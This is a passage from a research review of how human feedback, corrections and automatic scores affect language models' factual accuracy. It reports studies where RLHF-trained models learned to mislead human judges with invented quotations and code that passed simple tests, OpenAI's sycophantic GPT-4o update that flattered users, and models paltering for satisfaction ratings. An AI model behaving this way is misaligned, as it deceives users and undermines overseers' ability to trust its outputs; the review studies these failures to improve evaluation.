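Claim-by-claim checking avoids both problems. A program such as VeriScore splits an answer into verifiable claims and checks each one against web search results. If the results support *S* of the *T* claims, the answer's precision is *S*/*T*. A model can raise its precision by saying less, so researchers often add a recall score, min(1, *S*/*K*), where *K* is the number of supported claims they expect from a full answer. With *K* = 20, an answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 24 has a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%. Most readers would learn more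 from the second answer, despite its six unsupported claims.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that such scores also count true claims that have nothing to do with the question. Discarding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers. The choice of evidence, *K* and model judge each changed the results more than any training method did. Refusals can also distort scores. A model that answers two questions out of 100 correctly scores 2%. If it declines 65 of the others and the score ignores refusals, it scores 5.7%, though it still answers only two correctly.

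An automatic verifier can miss errors, so an answer that passes it may still contain them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that rewrites medical answers until a verifier no longer refutes any claim. In an audited sample with 59 true errors, the system fully corrected 38 and did harm in 4 cases. Across the final answers, 49 genuine errors remained, including 17 that the corrections had introduced.

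Overall accuracy is a poor test of a checker when most answers are correct. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), 86.86% of the answers are labeled correct, so a checker that approved everything would be right about 87% of the time. The researchers therefore measure how well their reward model finds the incorrect ones.

### Automatic consistency scores

DAE, short for dependency arc entailment, starts by dividing a sentence into grammatical links between pairs of words, such as "scene" and "faked". A model then decides whether the source document supports each link. Liu and colleagues turned these decisions into one score per summary:

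DAE score = supported links / all links

If a summary has 16 links and the model rejects two, the score is 0.875. QAFactEval turns parts of the summary into questions, answers them from the source, and scores how well the answers match the summary. Higher QAFactEval scores are better, but they aren't percentages.

Researchers can easily run both programs on thousands of summaries, but neither program counts errors. A DAE score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of summaries are accurate, because one false name may affect only a couple of links. The programs also misjudge correct text. Summaries that people had edited to remove every unsupported claim had an average DAE score of 0.898. The program therefore rejected about a tenth of the links, probably in some cases because the editors had missed errors and in others by mistake.

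### The DeFacto dataset

Liu and colleagues used both scores on DeFacto, the dataset that contains the iguana example. It consists of 2,561 XSum articles with summaries by Pegasus, which had no training on human feedback. Annotators on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, first had to pass a test, and relatively few did. They earned $1.20 to $2.00 per task at a planned rate of $12 an hour, which implies six to ten minutes of work. Each task had six steps:

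1. Decide whether the article supports everything in the summary.
2. If not, say whether the errors are intrinsic, extrinsic or both.
3. Explain the decision, even if the summary has no errors.
4. Select a sentence from the article as evidence.
5. Write instructions for correcting the summary, using the templates.
6. Edit the summary to follow the instructions, changing as little as possible.

The annotators found errors in 71.1% of the summaries. Extrinsic errors, which add information that is not in the article, occurred in 58.8%, and intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the article, occurred in 22.0%. Almost 10% of the summaries had both.

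To measure agreement between annotators, the researchers collected two more annotations for each of 100 summaries. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of annotators and, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a summary had any error and 0.56 for extrinsic errors, but only 0.19 for intrinsic ones.

If errors were as common in the 100 summaries as in the full dataset, those values imply that a second annotator would confirm an extrinsic error about 82% of the time and an intrinsic error about 37% of the time. An annotator can confirm that a name is missing by searching the article, but a misrepresentation is often a matter of interpretation. For example, one draft said that critics had called a council's decision to stop composting waste "catastrophic". The annotator thought the article strongly implied that the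 composting programme had been the catastrophe.

Some corrections removed true statements, as with *Planet Earth II*. In a summary about a biscuit factory, the annotator replaced "Wirral" with "Moreton", where the article placed the factory. Moreton is a town on the Wirral, so the draft wasn't wrong about the location. The annotator also changed the loss of "342 jobs" to an effect on "342 families", which is closer to what the article said.

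### Rewrites with and without feedback

The editing test used only the summaries with known errors, 701 for training and 779 for testing. Liu and colleagues trained a separate version of their rewriting model, T0pp, for each combination of inputs.

| Version of the summary | DAE | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Pegasus | 0.704 | 1.837 |
| Rewrite without feedback | 0.835 | 2.248 |
| Rewrite with instructions but no article | 0.857 | 2.289 |
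| Rewrite with explanation | 0.899 | 2.437 |
| Rewrite with instructions | 0.904 | 2.470 |
| Rewrite with instructions and explanation | 0.911 | 2.465 |
| Human edit | 0.905 | 2.550 |

DAE classified 29.6% of the links in the drafts as unsupported. Rewriting without feedback reduced this to 16.5%, and rewriting with both instructions and explanations reduced it to 8.9%. Almost two thirds of the improvement therefore required no feedback on the summary being corrected.

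But the model that scored 0.835 had already been trained on human edits, so only the gap between 0.835 and 0.911 isolates the effect of feedback on the particular summary. The rise from 0.704 to 0.835 combines the effects of a second attempt and of training on edits, and the test can't separate them because it includes no version of T0pp without that training. Every summary also needed correcting, so the test didn't cover deciding whether to correct one.

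The rewrites with both kinds of feedback scored slightly higher than the human edits on DAE and slightly lower on QAFactEval. These metrics probably can't distinguish between versions this good, and the results don't show that the model corrected summaries better than people.

People also judged 100 of the rewrites made with instructions. By majority vote, 97% were more consistent with the article than the draft was, and 91% followed the instructions. Each draft had a known error, and a rewrite that fixed only one of two errors could still count as more consistent.

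GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with earlier training on human feedback, needed less help. It had no training on DeFacto, but its prompt stated that the summary was inconsistent with the article. Its DAE score was 0.892 without the annotator's instructions and 0.910 with them. QAFactEval showed a larger gain in consistency, from 2.351 to 2.651. Without instructions, the model changed far more of the text. Its rewrites scored 36.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the human edits, compared with 72.2 with instructions and 76.0 for the original drafts. For a capable model, the main benefit of an instruction may be to limit the changes to what the person wanted.

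*Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with ChatGPT as the editor and ten worked examples in its prompt. Human instructions raised the DAE score from 0.699 to 0.884. Instructions from a small model trained on the human ones raised it to 0.803, a little over half the improvement from human instructions.

### The critic and editor models

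Liu and colleagues also trained T0pp as a critic that writes instructions for the editing model. The DAE score was 0.835 without instructions, 0.859 with the critic's instructions and 0.904 with human ones. The critic's instructions raised the score about a third as much as human instructions did.

Annotators found 39% of the critic's instructions useful for correcting the errors and 31% partly useful. Only 24% were equivalent to the human instructions, but this isn't necessarily a fault, since an editor can often fix an error by either deleting or replacing it. When GPT-3.5 was used as the critic, it replied that no editing was necessary 23.9% of the time, although every summary contained an error and the model was prompted for a correction.

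A third model, the editor, writes its own feedback and then the corrected summary. With T0pp, writing an explanation first raised the DAE score from 0.835 to 0.867, but writing instructions first lowered it to 0.804. An explanation of what is wrong may help the model find the error, whereas an instruction commits it to a correction that could be wrong. The pattern was weaker in T5-3B, one of the smaller models, which did slightly better on DAE with instructions.

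The researchers also trained a smaller editor on all the summaries, including those without errors, so it had to learn when to leave a draft unchanged. It scored 2.250 on QAFactEval, higher than five other systems designed to make summaries more consistent, despite much less training data.

### What deletion costs

Annotators most often corrected extrinsic errors by removing information. The edited summaries were about 13% shorter than the drafts and closer to the article's wording. The share of words found in the article rose from 70% to 79%, and a separate novelty score fell from 0.788 to 0.703.

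Deletion alone could explain that change. A 20-word draft would contain about 14 words from the article and six others. Deleting 2.7 of those six, or 13% of the draft, raises the share of words from the article to 81%. So the annotators probably didn't replace good paraphrases with copied phrases. But the corrected summaries contain less information, and a consistency score doesn't measure that loss.

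### InstructGPT

The DeFacto tests measure corrections to existing answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead measured whether training on human feedback reduces errors in first drafts. They made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to imitate contractors' answers, then using contractors' rankings for reinforcement learning.

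The main test of accuracy covered closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, in which the answer should contain only information from the user's text. Labellers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. GPT-3 had no training on human feedback, so the difference reflects the combined effect of imitation, rankings and reinforcement learning.

These percentages pool results from models of three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. Customers had written most of the test requests for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Closed-domain tasks were also a small share of customer requests, with summarisation at 4.2% and answering questions from a supplied text at 2.6%.

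The results were more mixed for false claims than for unsupported ones. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT also tended to answer questions with false premises as if the premises were true. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

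### Corrected image descriptions

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected only the faulty segments of a model's answers about images. The model, Muffin, had been trained to follow instructions but not on human judgements of its answers. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects.

The researchers used about 1,400 of these pairs for a version of DPO that gives corrected tokens five times the weight of unchanged ones. In an answer with 60 unchanged tokens and eight corrected ones, this raises the corrections' share of the total weight from 12% to 5 × 8 / (60 + 5 × 8), or 40%.

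Annotators then marked the errors in answers to 146 test questions. The study's headline 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate refers only to objects. The table below gives the share of answers with each kind of error. The middle column is for Muffin after training on VQAv2, a public set of questions about images with human answers. The full method also included this training.

| Type of error | Muffin | Trained on VQAv2 only | Full method |
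|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| Any error | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |

The share of answers with any error fell by 19.2 points, or about a quarter, and half of that fall came from training on VQAv2. The even split is only approximate, because with 146 questions a 9.6-point difference is less than two standard errors if the two results are independent. All of the improvement on objects and positions came from the corrections, while most of the improvement on numbers came from VQAv2. Ordinary DPO, which doesn't give corrected tokens extra weight, gave 57.5%, so the weighting mattered little.

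GPT-4's score for how informative its answers were rose from 33.4 to 40.0, so the model didn't become more accurate just by saying less. Each correction also seemed to improve accuracy more than each ranking did. With 200 corrections, the model had about the same error rate as one trained on more than ten times as many human rankings.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies seem to train a model on human corrections or rankings and compare its factual errors with those of an untreated model. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) includes one such comparison, using image descriptions. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-RLHF, which learned from human rankings, described objects that weren't in the image in 36.3% of its answers, compared with 44.6% for LLaVA-1.5 of the same size. The 7-billion-parameter versions showed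 no improvement (52.6% and 51.3%), and on a second test, both sizes of LLaVA-RLHF did worse than LLaVA-1.5. The two may not have started from the same model, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test.

Nam and Jeong reached much lower rates without human rankings. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe an image several times, and a larger model picked the most and least accurate descriptions for DPO. After DPO, the rates were 4.0% for the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 and 2.6% for the larger.

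A study of hospital records, *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. Clinicians counted errors in summaries without knowing which model had written them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, made 29 errors before it was fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries and 57 afterwards, although its writing became more fluent. The clinicians who wrote the training summaries probably included facts from outside the supplied notes, as the BBC's journalists did in their opening sentences, and the model learned to add similar details without access to those facts.

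The researchers also used an automatic detector to find unsupported statements and had the model revise its own summaries. Training the model on the resulting pairs with DPO, without human feedback on the summaries, reduced the number of factual errors from 29 to 15. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions of the notes stayed at 8. The detector matches medical terms between the notes and the summary, so it can easily miss a statement that uses the right terms wrongly.

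*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) used DPO to train a Mistral model to write nursing notes in a style that experts prefer. In one example, the trained model's note is more accurate and complete than the original model's, but a single example can't establish an error rate.

The retraining experiment by Amatya and colleagues gives reason for caution about all such gains. They applied five published methods that use automatic scores to train models to be more factual to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across four tests, there was almost no significant improvement over the original model, and two of the methods lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 25 and 18 points. The original studies had reported gains, but each had used its own baseline, data and measure. Training on human feedback might do better, but the gains in DeFacto, InstructGPT and RLHF-V were also reported by the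 researchers who developed the methods, and this report includes a near-repetition of only the DeFacto editing test.

### Which results are comparable

The table includes two earlier results, from GopherCite and from training on marked spans.

| Study | Human feedback | Baseline | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Instructions and explanation | Pegasus draft | DAE | 0.704 → 0.911 |
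| Liu and colleagues | Instructions and explanation | Rewrite without feedback, by a model trained on human edits | DAE | 0.835 → 0.911 |
| Liu and colleagues | Direct edit | Pegasus draft | DAE | 0.704 → 0.905 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Instructions, with ChatGPT editing | Pegasus draft | DAE | 0.699 → 0.884 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Model answers and rankings | GPT-3, no human feedback | Closed-domain answers with made-up information | 41% → 21% |
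| Yu and colleagues | Corrected segments, plus VQAv2 | Muffin, no human judgements | Answers with any error | 74.7% → 55.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Corrected segments | Muffin trained on VQAv2 | Answers with any error | 65.1% → 55.5% |
| Nam and Jeong | Rankings (LLaVA-RLHF, 13 billion) | LLaVA-1.5, possibly a different starting model | Answers with nonexistent objects | 44.6% → 36.3% |
| Seethakantha and colleagues | Summaries by clinicians | Llama 3.1, trained on human preferences | Errors counted by clinicians | 29 → 57 |
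| Menick and colleagues | Ratings and comparisons, used for best-of-64 | One draft from the same model, trained on approved answers | Plausible and supported answers | 50.4% → 80.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Marked spans | Model trained on human-written answers | Sentences a reward model classified as free of factual errors | 74.9% → 81.6% |

The three rows from Liu and colleagues are directly comparable because they use the same summaries and the same score. The row from Xiao and colleagues is close enough to compare with them, since it uses the same test set and its drafts scored almost the same as theirs. The two rows from Yu and colleagues are comparable with each other.

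Comparisons between the other rows would be misleading. A fall from 41% to 21% in answers with made-up information isn't necessarily better than a rise from 0.704 to 0.911 in supported links, because a single faulty link is enough for an answer to count as having made-up information. The GopherCite row also includes answers that failed because they didn't address the question. The second rows from Liu and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues give the best estimates of what human corrections add, because their baselines already include the other training.

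## Errors that human judges miss or reward

Human feedback can only remove the errors that people notice. A judge who can't check a claim still has to pick an answer, and may go by traits that are easier to see, such as confident wording, detail, length or agreement with the user. Selection and training then favour answers with those traits, whether or not the answers are accurate.

A judge who prefers confident answers can pick false ones more often than random selection would. Suppose 40% of a model's drafts contain a false claim, and half of the false drafts sound confident, compared with 30% of the accurate ones. If the judge always picks a confident draft when there is one, the pick is false 50% of the time with four drafts and 53% with sixteen. The same preference would reduce errors if accurate drafts sounded confident more often than false ones.

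### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They instructed the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers who couldn't see this instruction marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

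| Wording | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the wording became more assertive, crowdworkers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. The researchers' percentages match 6 errors in 48 answers, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57, so the increase could be due to chance. The decrease in errors found by crowdworkers is based on several times as many answers, so it is harder to dismiss as chance. Even if every answer the crowdworkers marked as false really was false, they missed roughly 90% of the errors in the assertive answers and over 40% in the cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks aren't perfectly neutral.

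Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay left little time for it. They earned 60p per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

Errors that people do notice may also count for little in their overall judgement. In a separate test on 900 answers, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Assertiveness and quality ratings were strongly correlated (0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

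Judges who dislike an answer overall can also lower the marks they give it for factual accuracy. In one study, crowdworkers who were shown an answer to a different question marked it as less factual, even though the instructions told them to ignore the question when judging facts. A developer who asks for a separate accuracy rating may therefore get a second rating of overall quality instead.

Majority voting works well against random mistakes, but it makes annotators more likely to miss errors that are hard to see. If three annotators each have an independent 10% chance of spotting an error, a majority will spot it only 2.8% of the time, but at least one will spot it 27% of the time. Hosking and colleagues combined four judgements of each answer by taking the most common one, so voting may explain part of the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers. For rare errors that are hard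 to see, a developer should probably recheck any answer that even one annotator marks.

Using expert raters is a direct way to address hasty checking. Experts are expensive, so a developer might send them only the doubtful answers. Crowdworkers' marks are a poor way to find those answers if crowdworkers miss nine in ten confident errors. Having experts check a random sample avoids that problem. An estimated error rate of 20% has a standard error of about five percentage points with a sample of 59 answers, and two points with 400.

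Asking people to review their own choices is a weak safeguard. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences after they had compared two texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. The reward signal halved when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. But the models' accuracy on the standard test of choosing between two answers hardly changed, so a developer who looks only at that test could easily miss the damage.

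The models in the 2023 study are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer obvious mistakes. But the remaining errors are likely to be harder to find in three minutes, so this may not help the judges.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

A model can also learn to argue better for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to answer a question about a story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it.

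The researchers first trained the model to imitate human answers and arguments, then applied reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. In a third experiment, they rewarded a programming model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the task. They chose this reward because their human judges also relied on a few simple tests.

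The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the programs. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, although accuracy barely improved. The table gives the share of wrong answers the judges accepted as correct.

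| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Evaluations of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | Chatbot Arena comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first reward model, judges were wrong about 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than random guessing. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take about 15 minutes to read, so most judges can't have read them in full.

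The trained model got better at inventing evidence. When it defended a wrong answer about scientific publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were hard to follow but passed all three to five tests that judges wrote. Before training, its faulty programs had typically failed the first test.

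Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program had cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story at all. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so the model could learn almost nothing except how to be persuasive.

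Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model whose context window fits the full story. They also gave the story to the reward model and let Llama reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the story and hid it from the reward model again, but kept the other changes, Llama learned little and its accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or the human evaluation, so it isn't known whether the better-trained model's remaining errors would have fooled people.

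*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either.

This experiment shows what can happen when a judge without the evidence decides which answers earn a reward, though the critique seems right that it doesn't show what ordinary, well-run training does. Annotators also lack the evidence in some real tasks, for example when they rate a summary of a long report they haven't read. The remedy is to give both the annotators and the reward model the relevant source text, or at least quotations from it, as WebGPT and GopherCite did.

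### Criticism that a model writes for the rater

Another remedy for limited time is to have a model point out possible faults before a person judges the answer. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned models to criticize short summaries, using human criticisms as examples. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The criticisms also helped them find flaws that other people had deliberately added to mislead them.

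A critic that reports more flaws isn't always better, because it can invent them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), also from OpenAI, examined this problem and introduced a critic called CriticGPT. To create training examples, contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. CriticGPT learned from people's preferences among criticisms of this kind of code.

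On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, although most of those tasks didn't involve programming.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms. This is useful if the criticism goes straight to an editing model, which might otherwise change code that already worked.

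Both studies used long-outdated models. A newer critic should catch more errors, but it may also invent faults that are harder to dismiss. The 2026 test of critics' reasons suggests that human feedback is still useful, since GPT-5 mini assessed those reasons much better when it had a human comment to compare them with.

### Agreement with the user

People tend to like an answer that agrees with them, so feedback can train a model to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a user is sure that the BBC faked its scene of snakes chasing an iguana and asks how. An answer that describes a trick may get a better rating than one that says the snakes really chased the iguana. If users give such ratings often enough, the model learns to accept false premises. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

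The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

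The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But if users reward agreement, a model that agrees too much will do well in a trial that measures how much users like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results.

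The account doesn't include the number of factual errors the update caused, so it is evidence of sycophancy but only indirect evidence of false claims. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has led real systems to mislead people, but doubt that training on paid annotators' judgements does so to the same extent. Such a difference is plausible because an annotator usually has no personal stake in the question.

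The remedy is to test directly for agreement with the user. A developer can ask the same factual question several times, with the user claiming to believe the right answer, a wrong one or neither, and count how often the model's answer changes. This doesn't require anyone to judge whether a reply is pleasant. Expert testers should also be able to stop a release if they have doubts, even if the average rating is high.

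A model can also please people with vague or misleading statements. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. A program that checks an answer claim by claim can't catch paltering, because it would find every claim correct.

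Developers can't avoid these problems just by replacing people with model judges. Wu tested fifteen model judges, and they almost always gave in to explicit social pressure. They usually detected that someone had swapped their earlier choice, but mainly by comparing it with the reasoning still in their input. Without that reasoning, they missed more than half of the swaps.

### Facts that the model doesn't know

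Even accurate human answers can teach a model to make things up if they contain facts that the model doesn't know. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on biographies of 500 people, then having it write short biographies of 183 others. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of a text's claims that are correct, here according to Wikipedia.

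A language model wrote better biographies when it could consult retrieved documents. It was then trained on those biographies and afterwards had to write without documents.

| Method | FActScore | Correct claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| No further training, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
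| Imitating biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring its own more accurate biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The preferred biographies in the last row were much more accurate than the rejected ones, but training on them increased the errors per biography from 22.0 to 34.9. The model probably learned to include details that a writer could find in documents, and invented them when it had no documents. The same may have happened when Llama 3.1 learned from clinicians' summaries.

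If an annotator edits an answer by deleting an unsupported name, the model can learn to leave out names that aren't in the source article. But if the annotator replaces a wrong date with one from an encyclopedia, the model may learn only that a good answer contains a date. Comparisons carry the same risk when annotators prefer an answer because of facts that weren't available to the model.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on its own knowledge when a request calls for facts. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 3,200 requests with human-written answers. For the factual requests, they replaced the human answers with ones that the model had written before this training. They also added a second reward to score accuracy separately from helpfulness, based on the share of claims that a program could confirm from retrieved documents.

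Compared with ordinary training, this raised FActScore by 5.6 points. On general requests, a model judge preferred the new model's answers 51.2% of the time, so they seemed no less helpful. But the model had judged the helpfulness of its own answers during training. The study is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar facts and a preference for long answers than about human raters.

### Separate labels for factual accuracy

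When people prefer a false answer, a developer can correct the preference before training on it. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, F-DPO, that also labels every answer 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a false or unsupported claim. If the preferred answer is labeled 1 and the rejected answer is labeled 0, the program swaps them.

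An annotator might prefer "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the single word "Canberra". The first answer is fuller and more confident, but false. Swapping the preference in favor of the factual answer teaches the model to prefer "Canberra". If both answers are factual or both are false, the original preference stays the same.

F-DPO also puts more weight on pairs with one factual and one false answer. Ordinary DPO multiplies a difference *d* by a constant β (written λ in the earlier DPO formula) to get the margin. Here *d* measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. For these pairs, F-DPO first subtracts a penalty, 100 in the main tests, from *d*:

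margin = β × (d − 100)

With β at 0.1 and *d* at 10, as in the earlier example, ordinary DPO has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31, so the pair has less and less influence on training. The F-DPO margin is −9 and the loss is 9, so the pair keeps nearly its full influence. That influence falls by half only when *d* reaches 100, which means the probability of the factual answer relative to the false one has grown by a factor of about 10⁴³, so in practice the model never stops learning from such pairs.

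The researchers started with about 80,000 comparisons by people and models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and a model wrote false versions of correct ones. The final training set had 45,000 pairs, including 20,000 with one factual answer and one false one. The seven models in the table had already learned to follow instructions. Each figure is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

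| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased the rate for five of the seven models. This is newer evidence that training on preferences can make answers less accurate, though it doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences, because models supplied some of the preferences. The rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test questions, few enough that the smaller increases could be due to chance.

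F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for every model, but Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than it started. In tests on five of the models, swapping the pairs without changing the margin also helped. For Qwen2-7B, the rate was 23.8% after ordinary DPO, 17.6% with swapping alone, 15.0% with the margin change alone, and 8.2% with both.

The gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, whose requests didn't come from the training data. Most models already had rates below 5% on this test, which left little room to improve. Qwen3-8B had the largest gain in the main test, but its rate on AlpacaEval rose from 1.7% before training to 2.0% with ordinary DPO and 3.0% with F-DPO. F-DPO did better on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

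GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so F-DPO may partly have taught the models to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers, which is good but leaves room for mistakes shared by both. Its accuracy scores also reflected other qualities. One answer scored 1 out of 10 for factual accuracy because it went along with a request to break into encrypted messages, while a refusal scored 9. Some of the measured fall in false answers may therefore come from more refusals.

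Swapping also depends heavily on how accurate the labels are. For example, in 100 pairs, people might prefer a false answer to a factual one 10 times, prefer a factual answer to a false one 10 times, and choose between two factual answers 80 times. If the program labels each answer correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will swap about 8 of the 10 pairs in which people preferred the false answer. It will also swap about 7 of the other 90, even though people chose a factual answer in all of them.

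It would be better if the program suggested swaps and a person checked them. In this example, an expert would need to check only about 15 of every 100 pairs.

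## Corrections from people who use the system

People who use a language model correct it because they want a better answer for themselves or for other readers, whereas paid annotators judge whatever answers a developer assigns to them. For example, a chat user might complain about a reply, a doctor might fix a draft note, or a volunteer might rate a proposed fact-check. This feedback costs the developer little, and the people who give it often know things that an annotator doesn't. But they respond only when they notice a problem and care enough to mention it, so an uncorrected answer may still be wrong.

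### Complaints in chat logs

Chat users seldom fill in a feedback form, but their next message often shows that something was wrong, for example by asking for labels missing from a chart. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such messages in two public collections. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat comes from people who shared their conversations in return for free access to GPT models.

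The researchers sorted user feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for missing information. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the type of feedback.

The study used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in a much larger set of conversations. In a test on hand-labelled conversations, the model found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. By the study's counts, over 60% of the hand-labelled messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been about as precise. Some of the noise in the data may therefore come from the detector rather than the users.

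Praise was a poor guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS data, many of them came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. The researchers therefore focused on complaints.

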